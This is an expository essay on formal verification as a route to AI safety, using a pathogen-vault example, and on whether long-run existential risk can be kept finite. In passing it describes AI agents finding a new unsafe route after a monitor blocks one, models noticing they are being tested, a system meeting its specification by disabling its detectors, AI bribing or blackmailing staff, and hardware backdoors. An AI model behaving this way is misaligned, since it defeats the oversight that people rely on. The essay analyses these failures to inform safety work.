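Labour was the main limit on software verification for years. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, more than a thousand times as many as seL4. At the rate of the seL4 proof, about 800 lines per person-year, verifying a program of ten million lines would take around 12,600 person-years. It could take more, because every new operation must preserve the old invariants. The seL4 team's largest extension is somewhat reassuring. It added 37% to the prototype and changed another 12%, and the new proof work took about 32% as much effort as the team had already put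 in.

None of the projects described above covers a complete system of the kind that runs a phone, a bank or a power grid. AI-written proofs make such projects far easier, but somebody still has to state what the software should do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus's company sells verification, so it has an interest in this view, but the OpenAI papers and CPython both support it. The abstract specification of seL4 is about a third the size of its C code, which makes it easier for people to review. Bugrara doubts that verification is useful when the specification is longer or harder to read than the program.

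The laboratory's engineers have an easier task than someone who wants to verify Linux. They could run the AI system as an ordinary program on a kernel like seL4, which can hold an uncertified program inside fixed limits, and allow only the gate to send commands to the vault. They would then need full proofs for the kernel, the gate and the software that operates the lock. Together these might total little more than ten thousand lines, an amount of code that people could already verify by hand in 2009.

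## From correct code to a safe system in the physical world

The laboratory's engineers could prove that their gate never sends the command to open the vault without a valid request. But they want the pathogen to stay inside, and that also requires the bolt to stay shut when no command arrives, the walls to hold, the technicians to take nothing out, and the processor to work as its manual describes. No proof about a program can establish these facts about the laboratory.

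### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes bringing such facts into the proof as stated assumptions. It calls an AI system *guaranteed safe* if three parts together give a quantitative guarantee of its safety. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The AI can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them.

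Without a world model, a specification can mention only what enters and leaves a program. With one, it can mention outcomes, for example: "In any year, the chance that the vault opens without authorisation is at most 1 in 100,000." A simple world model of the lock might contain three assumptions:

1. The bolt moves only when its motor receives current.
2. Current reaches the motor only when two switches, one after the other, are both closed.
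3. Each switch has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of jamming in the closed position, and the two jam independently.

The verifier combines these assumptions with the proof that the gate never closes either switch without a valid request. An unauthorised opening then requires both switches to jam. The chance of that is at most 1 in a million per year, so the lock meets the specification. But if a single power surge could weld both switches shut, the third assumption would be false. The chance of an unauthorised opening could then be as high as 1 in 1,000 per year, a hundred times the limit, although every step of the proof would still be valid.

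Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the rule holds in every possible world |
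| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: a complete formal statement of everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated tests that adapt their inputs to provoke a failure | 9: a sound upper limit on the chance of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

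They consider a verifier of level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. At level 8, testing includes a calculation of how much of the system's possible behaviour the tests have covered. One system can also mix levels. The rule that the gate never sends an unauthorised command covers every message the outside world could send, so it needs no model of that world. The switches need a model based on engineering data, and the model of the technicians will probably be cruder.

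### Hardware that demands a proof

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want machines to enforce the proofs. They extend proof-carrying code to hardware. Processors would run only programs that carry a proof of compliance with the processor's own specification. Drones, DNA synthesisers, locks and other machines that act on the world would contain a secure chip that checks a formal rule before each action, an arrangement they call a *provable contract*. Further contracts would control how people may change existing ones, for example by fixing a voting procedure.

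In one of their scenarios, a terrorist group has an AI design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. Under their scheme, the design software, the processors, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the group would have to get past all four checks.

The vault's lock could work the same way. Before moving the bolt, its chip might require the signatures of two staff members and a proof that the laboratory's outer door is shut. An AI system could supply the proof, since the lock relies only on the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest sensors that detect tampering and respond by erasing secret keys or even destroying dangerous biological material. They acknowledge that an attacker could set off the sensors on purpose to disable the system.

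They argue that proof is the only way to control a highly capable AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930, by which a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it holds in every structure that satisfies them. Since every computer has finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable adversary may find. This is right in principle for a finite machine, because checking every configuration amounts to a proof. But that proof may be too long to write out, so failing to find one is weak evidence of a flaw. The inference fails for machines with unlimited memory, and the program that searches ZFC for a contradiction is a counterexample.

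Tegmark and Omohundro also write that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible. But that limit is only as reliable as the proof's description of the machine. They describe an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip during manufacture, and a rare instruction charges it until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's intended circuits would not cover the capacitor. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

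### How accurate the model must be

A processor's manual lists what each instruction does, but no such manual exists for a human body or a city. Nobody can measure the present state of either in enough detail to calculate what it will do next. Proofs about harm to people therefore seem to need models that science cannot supply.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes this objection to the DNA synthesiser. He estimates that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not know the function of about 40% of human RNA. But a synthesiser could avoid having to predict illness by refusing every sequence outside a list that biologists have approved, which a chip can easily check. As with other approval lists, this would exclude many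 harmless sequences, some of them medically useful.

The same reply works for other parts of the world. A sound model may be vague, as long as it never rules out something that can happen. The engineers do not need to predict the vault's temperature to the degree if they can show that it always stays below the point at which the seals soften. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that allows a set of possible behaviours and a verifier that checks the specification against each one. This is the over-approximation that abstract interpretation uses for programs, and it has the same drawback, because a model that allows too much makes it impossible to prove anything useful.

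If the engineers' model lets technicians do anything, no proof that the pathogen stays inside can succeed, because a technician might walk out with a vial in a pocket. If the model assumes that technicians follow procedure, the proof may succeed, but it does not cover a technician who has taken a bribe. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so the engineers cannot ignore this case. They can, however, change the building so that every exit has a scanner that reliably detects vials and locks the door. The proof might then succeed even if the model allowed any behaviour by one technician. This works for a vault with two exits, but it is much harder for a system that talks to millions of people, because nobody can redesign their lives to simplify the model.

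Hatfield-Dodds's general objection is that a world model moves the problem without solving it, since somebody must still show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly which threats matter and why a system would or would not cause them. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and outsiders can challenge them. This helps with the lock, because an electrician can investigate whether one surge could weld both switches. It helps little with a system that gives advice, because a model that predicted whether each piece of advice would hurt somebody would be about as hard to build as a safe adviser.

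Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, accurate models of the world must be possible. This reply is weaker because a planner needs to predict only the course of events it has chosen and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a safety proof must cover every course of events the system could start. The AI's knowledge of the world may also be spread over billions of parameters that nobody can interpret.

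Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Results from the annual competition for neural-network verifiers support him. But the objection does not apply to a design that checks each output instead of verifying the network. Tegmark and Omohundro avoid the problem differently. They expect neural networks to discover useful methods, which AI systems would then rewrite as ordinary code with proofs. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, a civilization that ran only rewritten code would lose some of the abilities it wanted.

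Uncertainty about the model can also enter the guarantee as a number. Suppose that the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong in any one step, and that the verifier has proved the system safe for n steps within the model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that the system is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step lasts an hour and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for ten years, or about 87,600 steps, is 92%. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is hard for events so rare that nobody has seen one.

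Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two ways to limit this loss. The first is to certify a system for a short period and require a new check before it continues. The second is to compare sensor readings with what the model allows, and to hand control to a simpler, trusted backup system when they disagree. A self-driving car's backup must be able to bring it safely to a stop, since switching off the controller at speed would cause a crash. The vault is an easier case because its backup only has to keep the bolt shut. Neither measure helps if the mismatch causes harm before any sensor registers it.

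### The gap between the specification and the harm

Even with a perfect world model, the engineers could certify the wrong thing. They need to replace "harm" with a specification that a machine can evaluate. Suppose they require that no detector outside the vault ever registers the pathogen. In ordinary use, meeting this requirement would be a good sign that the pathogen is contained, but a system could also meet it by switching off the detectors. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this to *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that systems more capable at planning may need more accurate specifications.

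Engineers could try to learn the specification from human choices, but different goals can lead to the same choices. A technician who always wears gloves may want to avoid infection or may only want to pass inspection. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that for most kinds of data, even an unlimited amount would not resolve this ambiguity. They are more hopeful about specifications for whole systems. Engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything, even though nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

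Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. Let O stand for whether an action is really harmful, and H(O) for its entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer is in advance. Let I be the specification, and I(O; I) the amount of information it provides about O. Young's theorem is that, if harm is ambiguous or depends on context,

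I(O; I) < H(O).

So some uncertainty about what is harmful always remains, however long the specification is. The result assumes that harm depends on something outside the specification, and that assumption already contains much of the conclusion. It also doesn't show that a specification must let some harm through. A rule that forbids every action gives no information about which actions are harmful, so I(O; I) is 0, yet it blocks every harmful action. The inequality limits how well a rule can separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Engineers can accept poor separation if the rule forbids too much rather than too little and still allows the work they need to do.

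Young proposes limiting what a machine can physically do, whatever its software does. A circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, and persuasion has no effect on it. Limits on a robot's speed, force and reach could work the same way, but they would not stop a system that does damage through messages.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by choosing a series of actions, show how large the gap is in practice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents built on language models. On one benchmark, language models translating plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language got the meaning right between 24.8% and 34.2% of the time. If a translation is wrong, even a sound verifier will check the agent against the wrong rule.

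Another study in the review tested agents that carry out transactions for customers. Monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When a monitor blocked one unsafe route, the agents often found another. Approving one action at a time therefore does not ensure that the whole plan is safe or useful. Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning while also keeping the agent useful. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their nine main claims. Each of these seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings, so the percentages may change substantially.

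### What testing can add

Developers mostly rely on testing instead. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, which suggests a failure rate below about one per million miles. But if human drivers notice that these cars always give way and start to drive more aggressively around them, the estimate no longer applies. Tests also miss problems that testers do not think of. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day.

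Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison makes a good case for theory, but it leaves out a difficulty peculiar to AI. Unlike a bridge, an AI system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testing therefore has difficulty ruling out a system that behaves well only because it has detected a test. During tests, some models have already generated text suggesting that they might be in one. Such text does not show that the model would behave worse outside a test, but it does make good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

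Proofs cannot replace testing, because the numbers in a world model have to come from measurements. The engineers know how often switches jam because somebody has tested thousands of them, and a switch cannot recognise a test and change its behaviour. It makes sense to test the simple physical parts and use proofs for the gate between those parts and the AI.

### Where the work stands

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, has tried to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched and Nora Ammann now directs. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme's founders hoped this would build a consensus that people should use powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers.

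ARIA has since narrowed the programme. It cancelled a plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI, because Dalrymple expected general models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). ARIA then dropped a second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. It had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that this hope had proved false. In *Safeguarded AI*, her revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

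The applications now start with cybersecurity, where much of what engineers must model is software. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, whose equipment used to communicate over dedicated wires and now often uses the internet. In an earlier American programme, verified components including the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, one of them a crewed helicopter. Anthropic's proofs for open-source libraries suggest that verification is also becoming much cheaper. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the agency was still accepting proposals to verify security-critical software in September 2026, and its programme runs until the end of 2027.

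ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and doubts about whether people would adopt gatekeepers, not because anyone had shown that world models were impossible. But the change leaves the most ambitious version of the proposal, in which a powerful AI acts on a complex physical system under a proof, without the large demonstration ARIA had planned. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still inspect. She also points out that a regulator needs a reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in question; for the vault, someone would have to examine the actual lock.

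### If Rice's theorem were false

Suppose Rice's theorem and the related results about events during a run were false, and the engineers had a fast algorithm that could decide any precisely stated property of any program. They would no longer need invariants, certificates or approval lists. They could run every program that met their specification, including the safe ones that a sound verifier now rejects, and they could check whether an AI model would ever send the command to open the vault. If they wrote a simulation of the laboratory, they could also check whether any sequence of actions released the simulated pathogen without triggering the detectors. That would expose many mistakes in the specification.

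But its answers would apply only to the simulation. If the simulation treated the two switches as independent, the algorithm would not detect a surge that welds both. It would also miss a capacitor that someone had added to the real chip, or a route out of the building that the engineers had left out of the simulation. It could not determine whether a chatbot's advice was harmful until somebody had defined harm. And it would protect nobody from a powerful AI whose owner chose not to use the algorithm.

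This remaining risk is already most of the vault's total risk, because the engineers can prove what they need about the gate without any such algorithm. For an AI system whose useful work is giving advice, we lack a definition of harm, and that problem comes before any question that Rice's theorem makes undecidable.

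## Whether the remaining risk rules out lasting security

Even if the engineers have certified the gate, tested the switches and put a scanner at every exit, one of their assumptions could still be false. The last step of the pessimistic argument, that such risks add up until catastrophe is certain, depends on how the risk changes from one period to the next.

### When small risks add up to certainty

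The *hazard rate* r_t is the chance of catastrophe in period t, given survival up to then. The chance of surviving the first two periods is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), and the chance of surviving forever is the endless product

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

If every hazard rate is below 1, this product is above zero exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite.

To see why, first suppose the hazard rates add up to infinity. Since 1 − r is never more than e^−r, the chance of surviving n periods is at most e^−(r₁ + … + rₙ), which shrinks to zero as n grows. Now suppose the sum is finite. From some period onwards, the remaining rates add up to less than 1/2. The chance of a catastrophe in any of those periods is at most the sum of their rates, so the chance of surviving all of them is more than 1/2. Only finitely many periods come before them, and the civilization has some chance of surviving each one,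 so its chance of surviving forever is above zero.

| Hazard rate | Survival after 1,000 periods | After a million | After a billion | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million in every period | 99.9% | 37% | about 1 in 10^434 | 0 |
| 1% in the first period, then half as much in each period as in the one before | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1%/n in period n | 93% | 87% | 81% | 0 |

The halving hazard starts 10,000 times higher than the constant one but is far safer in the long run, because its sum over all periods is only 2%. A hazard of 1%/n in period n also falls forever, but so slowly that its sum grows without limit and the probability of survival tends to zero. That probability takes about 7 × 10^29 periods to drop to one half. If each period is a century, the last stars will have burned out long before then.

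Surviving forever is a stricter standard than any civilization needs. If the future is finite, the total risk over that future has to be small, and even a constant annual risk can be low enough. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

Actual estimates of constant risk are much higher. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% per year. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, this implies about a 90% chance of surviving a century and less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. In a similar example from Ord's *The Precipice*, a constant risk of 1% per century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has existed. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90%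 chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

### One doubt or a stream of new ones

The hazard rate falls by itself if the doubt concerns a single fixed program. Suppose the engineers give the laboratory program a 1% chance of having a flaw, and a flawed program would have a 10% chance of opening the vault in any year. The hazard in the first year is 0.1%. If the vault is still shut after 50 years, a flaw has become much less likely, and the hazard has fallen to about 5 in a million. The total risk never exceeds 1%, however long the program runs, because a program without the flaw never opens the vault.

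The limit of 1% holds even if a flaw would give no early sign, as in a program that waits a thousand years before opening the vault. The engineers then learn nothing from the years of good behaviour, but they still took only one risk, when they connected the program. The same is true of the Goldbach program, since running it for longer doesn't make the conjecture any more likely to be false.

Each new or altered program adds risk. If a civilization approves a million programs a year, and each has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe that the check should have prevented, the risk is 0.1% per year, the same as in the Stern Review. To keep the total finite, the checks must become stricter over time. A civilization that accepts a total risk of 1% from all its future approvals could allow a risk of 1%/(n(n + 1)) in year n. These add up to exactly 1%, because 1/(n(n + 1)) equals 1/n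 − 1/(n + 1), so all the terms except the first cancel.

| Year | Risk allowed for the whole year | Risk allowed for each of a million new programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 million |
| 100 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a trillion |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 10^16 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10^14 | about 1 in 10^20 |

If the number of new programs grew by 10% a year, the risk limit for each program in year 100 would be about 1 in 10^16. It would take about three trillion trials without a failure to confirm even a failure rate of one in a trillion by testing, so the engineers would have to work out the rate from the ways the check could fail.

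Engineers can also reduce the number of gambles. The proof of a gate holds for every later version of the system behind it, so new versions add no doubt about the vault command. The risk then grows with the number of new things the engineers have to trust, which may be far smaller than the number of programs.

### Independent checks and shared flaws

Engineers can achieve very small error rates if the checks fail independently. Suppose each checker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving a given bad program. The chance that two independent checkers both approve it is 1 in a million, and the chance that k checkers all approve it is 1 in 1,000^k. Four checkers are enough to meet the limit in year 100, and seven are enough in year 1,000,000, when the limit is 100 million times stricter.

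Real checkers often share a weakness. If there is a chance c that some common flaw lets the bad program past all of them, and each otherwise fails independently with chance p, the chance of a wrong approval is

c + (1 − c)pᵏ.

If c is one in a million and p is one in a thousand, two checkers let the program through about twice in a million cases. Three checkers reduce that to just over one in a million, and even a hundred could not bring it below one in a million.

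Checkers can share a theory, a compiler or a specification, and AI systems that check each other's work can share blind spots because their designs are similar. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) lists such blind spots among the four things that make an AI system likely to drift from what its users want, and warns that they do more damage when models with similar architectures audit one another.

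Whether a shared flaw rules out lasting security depends on how many times the civilization risks one. It risks a contradiction in ZFC only once, no matter how many certificates rely on the theory.

Each new specification adds to the risk. If a civilization writes 1,000 specifications a year for new kinds of machine, and each has a one in a million chance of overlooking something catastrophic, the risk is again 0.1% per year. More proof checkers would not reduce it, because they would all check programs against the same faulty specification. Having separate teams write their own specifications, and requiring a program to satisfy all of them, would help as long as the teams didn't overlook the same danger. An old specification can also become wrong when the world changes, for example if the laboratory adds a delivery door that is missing from the specification's model of the building.

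### Wear and error in the machines

A certificate applies to one exact program text. If a memory fault changes a single character, the machine runs a program that nobody has certified. Such faults occur for as long as the hardware exists, so without correction they would produce a constant hazard.

Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, calculated how quickly archives lose data. In their basic case, an archive keeps two copies and loses the data if the second copy fails before anyone has repaired the first. Some faults, such as a crashed disk, are obvious at once, but others, such as a decayed bit, stay hidden until somebody reads the data. Using figures for a commercial disk and assuming hidden faults are five times as common as visible ones, they found a 79% chance of losing the data within 50 years if nobody looked for hidden faults.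 Checking the copies three times a year reduced that chance to 0.8%. With the same checks, it rose to 7.8% if one fault made the next ten times as likely.

More copies help much less when faults come together. In a simplified version of the model, each extra copy multiplies the expected lifetime of the data by

α × (average time between faults) / (time needed for a repair),

where α is 1 if faults are independent and smaller if one fault makes others more likely. For the disk in their example, with a fault every 1.4 million hours and a repair time of 20 minutes, an extra independent copy multiplies the lifetime by about 4 million. At the lowest value of α that Baker and colleagues consider reasonable, it multiplies the lifetime by only about 10.

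Even a tenfold reduction in risk from each added copy would be enough in principle. If a civilization added one copy per century, the risk would fall tenfold each century, and its sum over all time would be finite. But this assumes that α never falls further, and some events affect every copy. Baker and colleagues mention a New York data centre destroyed in the attacks of September 2001. Its backup across the river took over as planned, but staff could not reach it through the chaos in the streets, and it eventually stopped. One administrator's mistake can also damage every copy, and losing one encryption key can make them all useless. Baker and colleagues regard interruptions in funding as the biggest threat.

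An alternative is to store data in a form that needs no maintenance. De Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues (2013) took this approach in *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium* because they doubted that any controlled archive would last a million years. They sealed a tungsten pattern inside silicon nitride, a hard ceramic. A bit changes when random thermal motion carries atoms across an energy barrier. To keep errors at a level that software can correct for a million years, the barrier must be about 63 times the typical thermal energy. For a billion years it must be about 70 times, which is only about 11% higher.

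De Vries and colleagues heated a sample to about 200 °C for an hour and saw no damage, which in their model implies that it would last at least a million years at room temperature. Four hours at about 1,100 °C, a temperature that can occur in a house fire, destroyed the pattern. The researchers acknowledge that a heat test can't measure the risk of theft or a meteor impact. Such a disc can't run software, but a civilization could store a master copy of its checker on one, and working machines could compare their own copies against it.

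### Institutions that can copy themselves

The worst threats Baker and colleagues describe come from the people and organisations that look after the machines. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do the intellectual work people do) could remove much of this weakness. They conclude that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to run institutions that pursue them for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

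Human institutions change because their members die and their successors understand the rules differently. An institution run by AI could store its goals as complete copies of AI systems that understand them, with enough redundancy to correct every error. If people disagreed about what the founders meant, it could restart a stored copy and ask. It could test new AI systems against the old ones before giving them any power. If it also had no rival strong enough to overthrow it, few ordinary causes of institutional collapse would remain.

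Exact copying replaces a new doubt about each successor with a single doubt about the first system. A new official might betray the institution in a way that no predecessor would, but a perfect copy of a reliable AI system is as reliable as the original in the same circumstances. The argument therefore depends on somebody having built a first system that really pursues the stated goals, and no certificate can establish this for goals that nobody can specify precisely. Circumstances also change, and an institution that builds new kinds of AI to deal with them takes a new risk each time the old systems judge the new ones.

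Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's claim is about what is feasible, whether the values being preserved are good or bad. An institution that nobody can change will also preserve its founders' mistakes, and Ord counts an inescapable totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe. The idea also had less support at first than its consequences called for. Holden Karnofsky had argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that advanced AI could lead to societies that are stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he called his own treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy".

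### Programs that nobody checked

These calculations assume that every dangerous program goes through the check. Suppose 10,000 organisations could each run a program capable of ending civilization, and each has a one in a million chance per year of running one without a check. An unchecked program would then run about once a century. If one in a hundred such programs caused the catastrophe, the risk would be 1 in 10,000 per year, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be 37%. Better verifiers would not change this figure. As computing gets cheaper, more organisations will probably have the necessary equipment.

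A civilization can reduce this risk by limiting who has the equipment, by making unchecked runs less likely, or by building defences that stop such a program from causing a catastrophe. The most complete enforcement would be hardware that runs only proven code. Every chip maker would have to take part, since a single factory selling ordinary processors could supply everyone trying to avoid the rule. Governments would also have to trace or replace the powerful processors already in use, and inspect factories and data centres in one another's territory.

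Such a system would greatly restrict freedom. Whoever wrote the specification for the chips would decide what anyone could compute, and a government could use it to ban private encryption or software that its opponents use. If everyone had to use the same chips and specification, a mistake in either would affect the whole civilization. If the system made a dictatorship impossible to remove, it would cause one of the catastrophes it was meant to prevent.

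Requiring proofs would also reduce competition. Large companies can pay for proofs more easily than small ones, and a company that controlled the approved verifier could shut out its rivals. A country that enforced the rule alone would slow its own developers while others carried on. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* that safety from existential risk is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute, so each country would rather leave the cost to others. Uniting all countries would help, but some already hold 5% or more of the world's population. A world government would have at most about twenty times as many people to protect as one of these countries, so Thorstad expects it to give the problem at most about twenty times as much importance.

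Enforcement could be much narrower if only the machines that can do great physical harm, such as DNA synthesisers and the vault's lock, required proofs. People could then run whatever they liked on ordinary computers, fewer devices would need inspection, and fewer people would need permission. But this would not stop a program that did damage by persuading people or by exploiting flaws in unverified software.

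### Whether the risk can keep falling

Ord gives several reasons to think the risk per century could keep falling. Some work, such as understanding the dangers or building institutions that take them seriously, also reduces the risk in many later centuries. Humanity may also stop encountering new dangers if technology reaches its limits. He describes the total acceptable risk as a budget that all generations must share.

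Economists have asked whether growth would reduce the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Technology rises through every level once, so the total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, so it reduces the total risk if that total is finite. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain at the original speed, so faster progress can't make survival less likely. Stopping at the present level would make catastrophe certain in this model, because the present hazard would continue forever.

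That model contains no reason for the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption in return for safety. New technology makes the world more dangerous, but it also makes people richer. The result depends on a number γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and if γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. The planner's best policy leads to three possible outcomes:

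- if γ is less than 1, the hazard settles at a constant level, and catastrophe is certain;
- if γ is exactly 1, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and catastrophe is still certain;
- if γ is greater than 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, and the civilization may survive forever.

In the last case, a rich society gains so little from further consumption that it spends a growing share of its resources on safety. In an example with γ at 1.5 and a hazard of 0.1% per year today, the hazard rises for about another 25 years and then falls, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The percentages only illustrate the model, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some inputs to make the curve easy to see.

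Trammell and Aschenbrenner give two cases in which the argument for speed weakens. First, the acceleration may be unbalanced. If dangerous technologies speed up while the measures that contain them improve at their old pace, a finite total risk can become infinite. This could happen if AI systems multiplied the number of new programs faster than people learned to write specifications for them. Second, the danger may come from introducing technologies rather than from having them. If each new technology carries a one-time risk, faster progress brings the same risks forward and leaves the total unchanged, while a civilization that stopped developing would avoid the remaining risks. In their model of this case, the effect of speed is ambiguous, although a good policy response makes it more likely that speed helps.

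The doubts about new programs belong mainly to this second kind. Each new specification carries a risk, and writing it ten years earlier doesn't reduce that risk. Faster progress helps only if it also improves the checks before the civilization has to rely on them.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. In *High risk, low reward*, he examines the view that humanity is living through a short "time of perils", after which the risk will be very low. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six and blames the power of new technology. Thorstad replies that later technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain how people will learn to manage the danger.

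He finds the usual explanations too weak. The hope that humanity will grow wiser lacks detail, and he thinks voters would reject a government much more patient than they are. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 per century. An engineered disease or a hostile AI could probably reach a colony on Mars, and settlements around distant stars are many thousands of years away.

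Thorstad also criticises an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's growth model for treating consumption as the source of danger, whereas the people most worried about existential risk blame technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it. In the 2024 model, the hazard depends on technology, which addresses the first objection. The model still assumes that a planner chooses the best policy, and Thorstad points to election cycles and short-sightedness as reasons to expect worse policy.

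Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows that for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, a constant risk would have to be no more than about two in a million per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. Thorstad is responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who valued a cut in existential risk of the same size, one millionth of a percentage point, at a hundred million lives or more. Thorstad also doubts that people today can do much about risks a million centuries from now.

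The calculation is correct for a constant risk, but the conclusion changes if the risk might fall. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk will follow Ord's example, starting at 1% and falling by a tenth each century. They should put the chance of lasting a billion years at 9% or more, even if survival is impossible otherwise. So the dispute is about whether that 10% is justified, and Thorstad is right that the arithmetic can't justify it.

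Advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilization under a single body that can manage every risk. Thorstad leaves this explanation aside because it would need its own paper. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that could play this role. It could also enforce a rule against unchecked programs. If it worked, the hazard rate might fall as steeply as lasting security requires. But setting it up would be a very large gamble, because people would hand permanent control to an AI system whose goals they could not certify.
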